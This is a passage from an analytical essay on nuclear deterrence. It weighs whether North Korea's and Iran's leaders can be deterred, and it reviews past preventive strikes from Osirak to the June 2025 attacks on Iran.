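Cha did not think the Kims were mad. In an earlier article, *Is There Still a Rational North Korean Option for War?* (Cha 1998), he argued that North Korea's leaders could come to see war as rational "even if victory were impossible". The more they thought they were losing, the greater the danger of an attack, much as prospect theory would predict. In the book he proposed "hawk engagement", which meant offering North Korea enough to make peace worth keeping. If it cheated, the failed offer would help Washington persuade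 other countries to punish it.

Kang replied that North Korea had not invaded when it was roughly as strong as the South, so it was even less likely to invade after falling far behind. Scholars had been predicting a second Korean war since the first one ended, and deterrence had held throughout.

The 1990s were a hard test of Cha's argument. North Korea lost its Soviet aid, its founder died, and a famine killed at least several hundred thousand people. If losing ground made the regime gamble, it should have done so then. Instead it signed the 1994 nuclear agreement with Washington and accepted foreign food. That supports Kang, although Cha can reply that the aid and the agreement gave the regime a reason to hold back, as his own policy would.

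Kang's argument depends on North Korea having wanted to invade, and there is some evidence that it did. In April 1975, as Saigon was about to fall, Kim Il Sung said in Beijing that in a war Korea would lose only the border line and would be unified. China's leaders did not encourage him. American troops stationed in the South deterred an invasion, but they did not stop North Korea from sinking the Cheonan.

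In a 1994 article, *North Korea and the "Madman" Theory*, the political scientist Denny Roy argued that the regime's supposed madness was better understood as the behaviour of a weak state that benefits from seeming dangerous. In 2017, however, the same reputation helped Americans who wanted to strike first make their case.

### The debate over a preventive strike in 2017 and 2018

In July 2017 North Korea twice tested the Hwasong-14, its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser, argued that the United States could tolerate a nuclear North Korea as it had tolerated a nuclear Soviet Union. On 13 August an ABC interviewer asked H. R. McMaster, who held the post under President Trump, about her argument. McMaster said she was wrong and asked how classical deterrence theory applied "to a regime like the regime in North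 Korea."

He cited the regime's brutality to its own people, its threats to its neighbours and its murder of opponents, including Kim's half-brother, whom attackers killed with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport in February 2017. The murder suggests that Kim would use a chemical weapon on foreign soil. But like Saddam's gas attacks, it targeted someone who couldn't retaliate, so it is poor evidence of how Kim would treat a country that could destroy him.

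Kim's decisions in August 2017 are better evidence. North Korea announced a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with a large air base. Within a week state media reported that Kim had reviewed the plan and would watch American behaviour a little longer. He never carried it out, but he fired two missiles over northern Japan in the following weeks. In November he tested the larger Hwasong-15 and declared his nuclear force complete.

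The Pentagon worried about dangers short of a suicidal attack. In a report to Congress, quoted in FAS's *DoD* (2018), it wrote that nuclear weapons might allow "more frequent coercive behavior" and further increase Kim's "tolerance for risk". A ruler who can be deterred from attacking Los Angeles may still coerce other countries more often and take more risks.

By January 2018 some officials were reportedly considering a "bloody nose", a limited strike meant to shock Kim without starting a full-scale war. Cha had been expected to become ambassador to Seoul, but the White House dropped him after he objected to the idea. In *Giving North Korea a ‘bloody nose’ carries a huge risk to Americans*, Cha (2018) accepted that Kim might sell his missiles or use them to blackmail Washington into abandoning its allies, but thought the plan contradicted itself. He asked why a strike would deter Kim from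 hitting back if Kim was undeterrable without one. If Kim was impulsive and close to irrational, nobody could count on him to recognise that the attack was limited.

An advocate could avoid that contradiction by proposing to destroy the whole arsenal, but this would mean finding every missile and accepting the danger to Seoul. Conservative institutions, as well as doves, published arguments against a preventive strike. A Hoover Institution commentary cited North Korea's chemical and biological weapons and its 10,000 artillery tubes near Seoul, and concluded that the country's growing ability to hit the United States did not justify the risk. The Heritage Foundation's *Save Preemption for Imminent North Korean Attack* argued that the United States should not strike until there were convincing signs that an attack was coming.

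John Bolton, the State Department's arms control chief under Bush, made the opposite case in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 February 2018. In *The Legal Case for Striking North Korea First*, he argued that the traditional test of an imminent threat predated nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The CIA's director had said that North Korea might be a handful of months from being able to deliver a nuclear warhead to the United States. Bolton wrote that because American intelligence had gaps, Washington should not wait until the very last minute.

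Bolton treated Kim's ability to attack as the emergency, without showing that Kim was preparing to attack. The gaps in intelligence also weaken his case, because planners who can't tell when a weapon will be ready may not know where all the weapons are.

Eight days later, Trump agreed to meet Kim. It isn't clear how close Trump had come to ordering a strike, and he never fully explained why he didn't. Bolton had replaced McMaster by the time Trump and Kim met in Singapore in June. Their talks broke down in Hanoi the following February. North Korea did not test another ICBM until 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026), the country then carried out more than a dozen ICBM flight tests by the end of 2024.

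North Korea has had missiles of this kind for over nine years and has not fired one at anyone. McMaster's fear has not come true so far, although Kim may never have wanted to attack. Supporters of a strike can fairly answer that waiting made any later attempt much more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service cites outside estimates of about 50 assembled warheads, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency expects North Korea's ICBM force to grow from ten or fewer in 2025 to perhaps 50 by 2035.

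### Orders to fire if the leader is attacked

A 2013 law allowed only Kim Jong Un, as supreme commander, to give the final order to use nuclear weapons. His enemies could hope to prevent a launch by killing him first, and South Korea openly planned strikes on the North's missile launchers and leadership.

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law to make an attack on Kim's command of the nuclear forces look futile. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) quotes its main provision, that if an attack endangers that command, a strike will be launched "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

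Suppose an American strike has an 80% chance of killing Kim before he can give an order. If Kim alone can order a launch, and would do so if he survived, the chance of a nuclear response is 20%. His officers might not fire after his death, since they might expect to live if they surrendered. But if they would fire even half the time, the chance rises to 60%, which makes trying to kill him much riskier.

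The law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first, either to take the initiative in a war or when a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon". NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, notes that Russian doctrine has no comparable provision for non-nuclear attacks that have not yet happened. South Korea also plans to strike first in a crisis, so each side has a reason to fire quickly if it thinks the other is about to. Ellen Kim, an analyst in Washington, warns in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* (2022) that handing launch decisions to automatic procedures at lower levels adds to the instability.

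A revised constitution adopted in March 2026 confirmed Kim Jong Un's command of the nuclear forces and allowed him to delegate it to a state nuclear command organisation. In *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War interprets this as another response to the threat of a strike on the leadership, but questions how willing he is to share control in practice. Delegating command to protect himself from an American strike also requires Kim to trust his generals with nuclear weapons.

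The 2022 law includes a promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, technology or weapons-grade material. That promise is hard to trust because North Korea helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007. Washington imposed no serious punishment and took North Korea off its terrorism list in 2008. North Korea is not known to have given anyone a nuclear weapon, but its leaders had little reason to fear punishment for selling the technology.

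### Coercion behind the arsenal

In January 2023 US intelligence agencies estimated how Kim would use his growing arsenal up to 2030. The government declassified part of their assessment, the National Intelligence Council's *North Korea* (2023), that June. The agencies judged that Kim would most likely use threats, and possibly limited conventional attacks, to win concessions, trusting his nuclear weapons to deter a strong response. They thought he was much less likely to try to seize territory or dominate the peninsula by force, and very unlikely to keep the weapons purely for defence.

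The agencies expected Kim to use nuclear weapons only if he thought his regime was in peril and that conventional or chemical weapons would not be enough. This view is close to the middle position in the wider debate.

The council also noted that Kim had so far relied mostly on coercion that killed nobody. He has largely continued to do so. In 2024, for example, North Korea floated thousands of balloons carrying rubbish into South Korea.

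Han (2026) takes a darker view in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, arguing that the arsenal has outgrown its original purpose of protecting the regime and now serves coercion and war-fighting. North Korea has rehearsed tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, and its long-range missiles could make Washington hesitate to intervene. These exercises show that Kim has plans for fighting a nuclear war, but a ruler concerned only with defense could have such plans too. The Heritage Foundation judges in *North Korea* that South Korea's forces would outmatch the North's in a conventional war. A state that expects to lose such a war has reason to plan for early nuclear use, as NATO once did against the Soviet Union.

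Kim's largest military venture has been in Europe. From late 2024 he sent thousands of troops to fight for Russia against Ukraine, and he also supplied shells and missiles. South Korean intelligence estimated in September 2025 that about 2,000 of the soldiers had died. Kim was willing to let soldiers die, but he ran little risk himself because he was helping a nuclear power against a country that was in no position to attack North Korea. Analysts believe he received food, fuel and possibly sensitive military technology in return.

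In its 2023 estimate, the National Intelligence Council listed conditions that could lead Kim to choose an offensive strategy. One was confidence that Beijing and Moscow would not oppose him. North Korea and Russia signed a defence treaty in June 2024, which brings the Moscow part of that condition closer to being met. The estimate may therefore be out of date.

### What Pyongyang took from the attacks on Iran

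Kim has used the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 to defend his decision to keep nuclear weapons. In a speech in March 2026 he said that "the present situation clearly proves" North Korea was right to reject American pressure and "sweet talk". He didn't name Iran, but Ripley, in *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea’s decision*, had little doubt that he was referring to it. North Korea had already drawn much the same conclusion from Libya.

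While inspecting nuclear facilities in November, Kim said again that any attempt to deny North Korea's nuclear status would be "an open declaration of war", according to The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons*. The United States, South Korea and Japan remain committed to North Korea's complete denuclearisation, and he has not gone to war over it, so his threats are a poor guide to what he will do. Panda (2026), in *What Kim Jong Un’s latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*, suggests that the inspection may also have signalled what kind of arms control talks he would accept. He has said he will meet Trump again if Washington accepts North Korea as a nuclear power.

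The war also gave Kim reasons to be more nervous. Its opening strikes killed much of Iran's leadership, weeks after American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (2026) notes that American forces had visibly built up before both operations. Pyongyang may therefore treat the next build-up near Korea as the start of an attack, even if Washington means it as a deterrent or an exercise, and may want to act before the reinforcements arrive. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* raises the concern that North Korea will become more willing to use nuclear weapons early.

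Kim's claim that the bomb made the difference is plausible but incomplete. According to 38 North, the United States decided against destroying North Korea's nuclear programme in 1994, twelve years before the country's first nuclear test. Washington held back because of the damage that conventional artillery, and perhaps chemical weapons, could do to Seoul, whereas Iran had no comparable threat to make.

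## Iran before the wars of 2025 and 2026

People who call Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong Un undeterrable usually point to recklessness, cruelty or bad information. Those who say the same of Iran's leaders point to religious belief. They argue that the leaders expect the world to end soon and welcome the prospect, so no threat of retaliation would stop them.

Iran had no nuclear weapon through the end of 2024, so nobody could observe how it would behave with one. But since the 1979 revolution, its leaders have often had to choose between their cause and their own survival.

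### The apocalyptic reading

In August 2006 the historian Bernard Lewis set out the case in the *Wall Street Journal* that Iran's leaders could not be deterred. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, president since the previous year, often spoke of a coming saviour, and Lewis believed that he and his followers thought the final struggle between good and evil had begun. Lewis considered two possible deterrents to a nuclear attack on Israel: the attack would also kill Palestinians, and Israel would surely retaliate. He thought Iran's leaders did not care about the Palestinian deaths, and that a "suicide or martyrdom complex" weakened the threat of retaliation. In his closing lines, reprinted by Israel National News, he wrote that for people with this mindset mutual assured destruction "is not a constraint; it is an inducement".

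Lewis also noted that Ahmadinejad had promised to answer an international offer on Iran's nuclear programme by 22 August. That year the date fell on the night when many Muslims commemorate Muhammad's flight to heaven. Lewis suggested that the date might suit "the apocalyptic ending of Israel", though he called this far from certain. Iran offered to resume negotiations that day, as Boing Boing's *World still here* (2006) pointed out.

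One wrong guess about a date doesn't refute the rest of his argument, but his evidence was thin. To show indifference to Muslim deaths, he cited the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, but the bombers belonged to al-Qaeda, a Sunni group that Iran's Shia clerics did not control. From Iran itself he cited speeches and schoolbooks, including a passage in which Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, promised either victory or martyrdom, but many governments have taught children that it is glorious to die for the cause.

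Politicians have made the same claim. In 2009, shortly before he became Israel's prime minister for the second time, Benjamin Netanyahu told *The Atlantic*, "You don't want a messianic apocalyptic cult controlling atomic bombs." HuffPost (2009) noted that he did not rule out diplomacy.

On 31 March 2026, a month into the American and Israeli war against Iran, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Fox News (2026) that Iran's leaders believed it was their calling "to usher in the end of the world". He conceded that this sounded "fantastical" but insisted that it was "absolutely true", according to the State Department transcript excerpted in Daily Alert's *Rubio* (2026). He then cited Iran's long-range rockets as proof that it wanted nuclear weapons. Even if they prove that, a government that only wanted to protect itself would build the same rockets. Rubio also said that Iran aimed to become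 "the next North Korea", a country that has never used its long-range missiles against anyone.

Rubio had sounded different a year earlier. JNS's *Iran at ‘threshold of a nuclear weapon,’ Rubio tells Hannity* reports that in May 2025 he said Iran could be prosperous and peaceful and that President Trump hoped it would take the chance. Iran Watch's *Secretary of State Marco Rubio with Maria Bartiromo* reproduces a June interview in which he warned that a bid for nuclear weapons would put the regime at risk. Neither the offer nor the warning would influence people who wanted the world to end.

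### The Hidden Imam

These claims draw on a real religious belief. Most Iranians are Twelver Shia Muslims, who hold that Muhammad's authority passed to a line of twelve imams. They believe the twelfth, born in 868, disappeared as a small child, has been alive but hidden ever since, and will one day return as the Mahdi, a saviour who will set up a just government over the whole world. Some traditions about his return are very bloody. In one, a third of humanity dies by his sword and another third by plague.

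Believers disagree about whether they can hasten the Hidden Imam's return. Khalaji (2008) explains in *Apocalyptic Politics* that, in the traditional view, God alone decides the date and people can hasten it only by prayer and obedience. Many traditional scholars also considered any religious government before then illegitimate, because they believed only the Imam had the right to rule. They favoured quietism, waiting for him and staying out of politics. Khomeini broke with them by arguing that a senior religious jurist could govern in the Imam's absence. Iran's supreme leader takes his authority from that argument.

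Ahmadinejad's circle taught that believers had a duty to prepare for the Imam's return by fighting injustice, and could perhaps speed it up. Mehdi Khalaji, who spent fourteen years in the seminaries of Qom, the centre of Iran's clergy, thinks this owes more to modern ideologies such as Marxism than to Shia theology. He adds that some traditions place the return at a time of world chaos, and Ahmadinejad at times seemed eager to promote such chaos. But the only steps Ahmadinejad named were applying Islamic law and inviting world leaders to accept Islam. Khalaji found no clear sign of a secret plan, and he reasoned that Ahmadinejad's rivals would have exposed one.

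The ruling clerics have a practical reason to hope that the Imam's return is delayed. They govern on his behalf, and Khalaji imagines a cynic remarking that when he reappears, the supreme leader "is out of a job". Ali Khamenei, who became supreme leader in 1989, had the final say on war and the nuclear programme, while the president had no say over the armed forces. Khalaji found no eagerness for the Imam's return in any of Khamenei's speeches and concluded that Khamenei's highest priority was the survival of the regime. Khomeini had made that priority official, calling the safeguarding of the regime "a religious duty above all duties" and ruling that the government could suspend even the pilgrimage to Mecca if the country's interests required it.

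Iranian officials liked to cite a ruling by Khamenei that Islam forbids nuclear weapons, but Khalaji found little in Shia law to stop a ruling jurist from building them or from killing civilians on a large scale. A leader who can set aside religious law to protect the regime can presumably set aside his own ruling too. Khalaji also reported that apocalyptic belief was strong in the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that protects the regime, though he couldn't say how many of its members shared it. A successor from the Guard might not share Khamenei's caution.

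Both Ahmadinejad and Khamenei reportedly made some decisions by divination, such as opening the Quran at random and interpreting the first line on the page. One fundamentalist cleric hinted that Ahmadinejad dismissed the threat of an American attack because seers had told him none would come. A ruler who trusts such advice may badly want to live and still greatly underestimate the chance of punishment, much as Saddam did. Such misjudgment is a more plausible danger than a wish for the apocalypse, although Khalaji's evidence for it includes rumours and anonymous interviews.

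### What Iran would pay to destroy Israel

In October 2005 Ahmadinejad quoted Khomeini as saying that the regime occupying Jerusalem must vanish "from the page of time". *The New York Times* translated this as "wiped off the map". The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *The Iranian Leadership’s Continuing Declarations of Intent to Destroy Israel* (2012) accepts that the translation was loose but argues that it conveyed the meaning. Either version expresses a wish for the end of the state of Israel. Iranian leaders have repeated that wish for decades, but the wish alone doesn't show what they would give up to fulfil it.

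On 14 December 2001, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, imagined a day when the Islamic world had the weapons that Israel already had. In the usual translation, he said that one nuclear bomb would leave nothing of Israel, while one used against the Islamic world would only damage it. In a letter dated 26 December 2001, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, Yehuda Lancry, passed on a protest from the foreign minister, Shimon Peres, who took the speech as a plan to destroy Israel with nuclear weapons. Iran replied in a 2002 letter to the United Nations that Rafsanjani had described a "rationally probable" scenario which Iran could not encourage, and in which the "strategy of arrogance" would reach a dead end.

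Rafsanjani's phrase "dead end" does suggest a stalemate, in which Israel could no longer rely on its nuclear advantage. But he was also suggesting that Muslims could bear losses that Israel could not. His comparison leaves out that Israel would retaliate mainly against Iran. Analysts believe Israel has about 90 warheads, and submarines that could fire some of them after an attack. The Islamic Republic would not survive such a war, even though the wider Islamic world would.

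Michael Oren, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, said that some Israeli experts thought Iran's leaders might sacrifice half of all Iranians to eradicate Israel. Leaders willing to do that could still be deterred. Suppose a leader counts the death of half his people as a loss of only 5, the end of his regime as a loss of 100, and the destruction of Israel as a gain of 50. He would attack if he were sure that he and his government would survive, but not if he expected retaliation to destroy them. To ignore that threat, he would have to be willing to lose the state as well as its people.

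MEMRI (2022), a group that translates Middle Eastern media, found that when Iranian officials talked about destroying Israel, they mostly said that "resistance movements" supported by Iran would do the fighting. Those movements are largely Palestinian and Lebanese, as are most of the people living around them.

### The pragmatic reading

In *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009), the security analyst Andrew Grotto looked for evidence that Iran would accept its own destruction. The American Conservative's *Iran Still Isn't a Martyr-State* quotes his conclusion that such a bold claim should rest on "an avalanche of credible evidence". He found only a few opinion articles and a report by an Israeli think tank, which other writers kept citing. Grotto added that no government in recorded history had knowingly followed a policy that would directly destroy it. The burden of proof therefore belongs with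 those who say Iran would do so, though Japan's leaders came close in 1941 and a first case is always possible.

Ze'ev Maghen, an Israeli historian of Islam, argued in 2008 that Shia clerics had long discouraged people from expecting the Mahdi to return soon, and that the Islamic Republic had not abandoned this position. In *Religious Statecraft* (2018), the political scientist Mohammad Ayatollahi Tabaar argued that Iranian factions adopt and drop religious doctrines as their political needs change.

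The Jamkaran mosque near Qom fits Tabaar's argument. Pilgrims go there to drop petitions to the Hidden Imam into a well, and in recent decades the authorities turned a modest building into a vast shrine. The historian Abbas Amanat, cited in The New York Review of Books, traces this to a campaign by conservative clerics against the reformist president Mohammad Khatami. According to an article in E-International Relations, politicians likewise used the Mahdi mainly against rivals at home, and he played only a minor part in foreign policy. E-International Relations also published an opposing account, about an Iranian documentary that tied the Mahdi's arrival to Ahmadinejad's foreign policy and showed fighters training to storm Jerusalem. Some of the people who made and watched the documentary may have believed it, but such belief affects deterrence only if it changes what the supreme leader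 decides.

Senior American and Israeli security officials thought the claim did not apply to Iran. In February 2012 General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the Iranian regime a "rational actor". A month later Meir Dagan, who had recently retired as head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, called it "very rational", though "not exactly our rational". Both men were arguing against an early Israeli attack, so they had a reason to stress Iran's caution. But Dagan had spent years running covert operations against Iran's nuclear programme and was not complacent about it.

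### The war with Iraq

The best evidence that Iran's leaders embraced martyrdom comes from the Iran-Iraq War, which Saddam started in 1980. Iranian commanders sent waves of volunteers, some in their early teens, across minefields and into Iraqi gunfire. By mid-1982 Iran had recovered most of its territory, but Khomeini refused to make peace and fought for six more years, hoping to overthrow Saddam. By Iran's count, about 200,000 Iranians died in the war.

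In 1988 the war turned against Iran. Iraq recaptured ground, and the US Navy sank Iranian warships in the Gulf. In July an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Khomeini accepted a UN ceasefire later that month and compared the decision to drinking poison. He explained in a private letter, which Rafsanjani released in 2006, that his commanders saw no chance of victory for five years, and even then only with a huge list of new weapons. According to Khalaji, the decision left many young veterans depressed and doubtful of their leaders' sincerity, because Khomeini had told them that God had promised victory.

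Khomeini was willing to sacrifice other people's lives for years in a war he thought he could win, and he stopped when it began to endanger the state. He probably would have cared very little about a threat to kill more Iranian soldiers, but he did respond, slowly, to a threat to his government. Hawks can reasonably argue that in a nuclear crisis, there might not be six years for a leader like him to change his mind.

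### Nuclear concessions and 60% uranium

In 2002 an exile group revealed a hidden Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, and in April 2003 American troops overthrew the government of neighbouring Iraq. Iran halted its secret nuclear weapons programme later that year. In November 2007 US intelligence agencies judged that it had stopped mainly because of international pressure, and that "a cost-benefit approach" guided its decisions. The halt may be one of the few clear benefits of the Iraq war for non-proliferation. If so, hawks deserve some credit for it, but it also means that Iran's leaders responded to a threat.

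In 2015 Iran's leaders agreed to limit their nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Under the deal, made with the United States and five other powers, Iran shipped out about 98% of its enriched uranium and removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to break them one at a time. In April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz enrichment site, it started enriching uranium to 60%.

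Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60% is the hawks' strongest evidence about its nuclear aims. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of the unwanted isotope for each atom of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Enriching to 60% reduces that to fewer than one, which takes about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, usually 90%. Iran had no convincing civilian use for such material, and by late 2024 it had about 180 kilograms, enough for four bombs if enriched further. The stockpile shows that Iran wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Iran would use one.

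### Proxies and assassination plots

Iran has often killed or tried to kill people abroad, usually through others. In 2011 US prosecutors charged an Iranian-American and a Revolutionary Guard officer with plotting to kill the Saudi ambassador in Washington, possibly by bombing a restaurant. In 2022 they charged another member of the Guard with trying to hire someone to kill John Bolton, and in November 2024 they described an Iranian plan to kill Donald Trump. Iran denied all three plots, any of which could have started a war if it had succeeded. Iran's leaders seem to have counted on hired criminals to hide their role, as North Korea's leaders counted on denying theirs.

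The fighting that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 gives a more detailed record of how Iran's leaders responded to risk. Eric Brewer, who had earlier worked on Iran for US intelligence, reconstructed that record in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) from public statements, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials.

Militias that Iran supported in Iraq and Syria attacked American troops 19 times in ten days before the United States hit back. The first American strikes were mostly against minor targets, and by 11 December 2023 the militias had attacked 90 times. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers. Five days later the United States struck 85 targets. The attacks stopped on 4 February, after more than 170 in all. Brewer concludes that the deaths and the retaliation scared Iran into restraining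 the militias. One of the most important militias had announced a pause on 30 January, before the retaliation, so fear of it was probably already having an effect.

Months of weak retaliation had led Iran to expect little punishment for such attacks, and it kept encouraging them until they became dangerous. Deterrence is therefore unlikely to stop every rocket and drone, but the fact that Iran stopped encouraging attacks when the danger rose suggests that it was not indifferent to punishment.

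### Direct attacks in 2020 and 2024

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the Revolutionary Guard general who ran Iran's network of allied militias. Iran had to respond to the killing of a national hero, and five days later it fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, after warning the Iraqi government. The missiles killed nobody, but more than 100 Americans suffered brain injuries. Iran then said its retaliation was over. Even this carefully limited reprisal led to unintended deaths. Hours after the launches, a nervous Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an American missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

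Iran took a larger risk in 2024. On 1 April Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Damascus and killed seven Revolutionary Guard officers. On 13 April Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones from its own soil at Israel, a nuclear power, in its first direct attack on the country. The American Conservative had argued years earlier that a regime willing to invite its own destruction would attack stronger enemies directly instead of using proxies.

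Iran attacked in a way that limited the danger. Brewer notes that it signalled the attack in advance, publicly and privately, and sent slow drones first, which gave Israel and its partners time to prepare. They intercepted most of what reached them. Some of the restraint was unintentional, since many missiles failed to launch and Tehran almost certainly hoped more would get through. Israel replied on 19 April by destroying air-defence equipment that protected a nuclear site, and Iran did not retaliate.

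Israel then killed Hamas's political leader in Tehran in July and Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in Beirut in September. On 1 October Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles with much less warning. Iranian officials said the aim was more to save face with their allies than to restore deterrence. On 26 October Israel destroyed Iran's best air defences and much of its capacity to make missile fuel. Iran played down the damage and did not strike back.

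Israel's nuclear weapons failed to deter two Iranian missile attacks, as they had failed to deter Saddam's in 1991. But both times Iran stopped when continuing would have endangered something its leaders valued more than revenge. They had also not gone to war to save Hezbollah, their most important ally, when Israel crippled it.

### At the nuclear threshold

By October 2023 Iran was a threshold state, able to build a bomb fairly soon after deciding to. It could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one within weeks, though turning that into a working weapon would have taken longer. Brewer calls its strategy hedging, or deliberately keeping the option of a bomb without building one. Iran hoped that this option would deter its enemies, because an attack might push it into building the weapon.

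For about six months this seemed to work. Washington avoided censuring Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. In January 2024 the head of Iran's nuclear agency said that the country had "achieved such deterrence" without a weapon. After the April attack on Israel, Iranian officials openly threatened to build a bomb. A Guard general warned that Iran might rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened its nuclear sites.

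The threats then became rarer as the danger grew. In October 2024, while Iran waited for Israel's second reprisal, the head of its nuclear programme stressed that leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take many steps and a long time. Brewer infers that Tehran had decided such threats were more likely to provoke an attack than to prevent one. The election of a more moderate president, Masoud Pezeshkian, in July may explain part of the change, and no internal Iranian records are available to confirm either explanation. Still, leaders who wanted a final battle would have had little reason to make fewer threats just as one seemed near.

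Iran had reason to fear that its enemies would catch it if it tried to build a bomb. Israel's intelligence services had penetrated the country so deeply that they could kill a guest in a government guesthouse. Suppose the regime valued a finished bomb at 100 and expected to lose 200 if its enemies caught it before it finished. If staying at the nuclear threshold was worth 20, it would try for a bomb only if it put the chance of being caught below about 27%. But if it came to expect an attack anyway, and staying at the threshold was therefore worth −50, it would try as long as it put that chance below 50%.

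Iran lost its air defences and its strongest allies during 2024. Its leaders did not order a bomb, but its scientists quietly did computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that would shorten the time needed to build one. In July US intelligence dropped its standard assurance that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Brewer concludes that the more advanced programme made Iran less secure, because it was far enough along to alarm Iran's enemies and still vulnerable enough to tempt them to strike. By January 2025 American analysts believed that pressure was growing on Khamenei to restart the weapons programme he had halted in 2003.

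## What preventive attacks have done

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. All the aircraft returned, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back. Supporters of preventive attack have cited the raid ever since as proof that a few bombs can keep a dangerous ruler from getting a nuclear weapon.

### Osirak and the secret programme

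Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputed this in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians or international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the raid, Saddam Hussein backed a secret effort to enrich uranium and released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it. Dan Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that the nuclear workforce grew from about 400 to about 7,000.

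Israel's raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to a bomb. But by 1991 the secret programme was close to producing one, and American bombing in the Gulf War missed much of it. UN inspectors, who arrived after Iraq's defeat, found and dismantled far more. Saddam already wanted a bomb, as he had told his party in 1979, but the raid seems to have persuaded him to fund the programme properly.

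### The Syrian reactor

Syria is probably the best case for preventive attack. In 2007 Israel discovered a nearly finished reactor in the eastern desert, built with North Korean help, and asked President Bush to bomb it. US intelligence agencies were sure it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush declined, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September.

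Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Within seven years of the attack, the jihadist group Islamic State controlled much of the surrounding province, where a working reactor would have been at risk of capture.

Israel said nothing publicly about the raid for more than ten years. Its officials thought that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would find it easier not to retaliate if nobody forced him to admit what he had lost. Assad bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. He had lost one building but still had his government and army, and he had good reason to avoid a war.

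### The price of the 2003 war

The invasion of Iraq removed Saddam Hussein from power, but the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of WMD. It concluded that Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear programme had decayed steadily since 1991. Saddam had hoped to restart the programme once sanctions ended, and the war prevented him from doing so.

Nearly 4,500 American troops died in Iraq. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that violence had killed about 300,000 people there since the invasion, many of them in the civil war that followed. It put American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion, or $2.9 trillion including veterans' care through 2050. In the earlier example, where losing a city meant a million deaths, a war that kills 300,000 people is worth fighting only if it cuts the chance of losing the city by more than 30 percentage points.

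The war also made it easier for terrorists to get dangerous materials. In April 2003 looters broke into Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, and dumped out uranium ore concentrate so they could use the barrels for water. Islamic State, which grew out of the insurgency against the occupation, later made mustard gas and used it in Iraq.

### Delay and motive

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, found that between 1941 and 2000 states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, when they had already fought that country, when its government was highly autocratic and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The likely downsides of a strike mattered less than existing theories suggested. A second article by Kreps and Fuhrmann, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), found that attacks had modest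 success in delaying programmes.

Even a successful delay can backfire if the attack makes the target want a bomb more. Suppose a state has a 10% chance each year of getting a bomb, or about 65% over ten years. A raid that rules out a bomb for two years but doubles the yearly chance afterwards raises the ten-year figure to about 83%. The raid lowers the ten-year risk only if the later yearly chance stays below about 12%. An attacker can avoid this by bombing again whenever the programme revives, but it has to find the programme each time.

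### Twelve days in June 2025

On 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. On 22 June the United States joined the war, bombing the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and firing cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Esfahan. Iran fired about 500 missiles at Israel during the war. According to War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?* (2026), its reply to the United States was mostly symbolic. It fired at Al Udeid, an American base in Qatar, after giving a warning. President Trump announced a ceasefire on 23 June.

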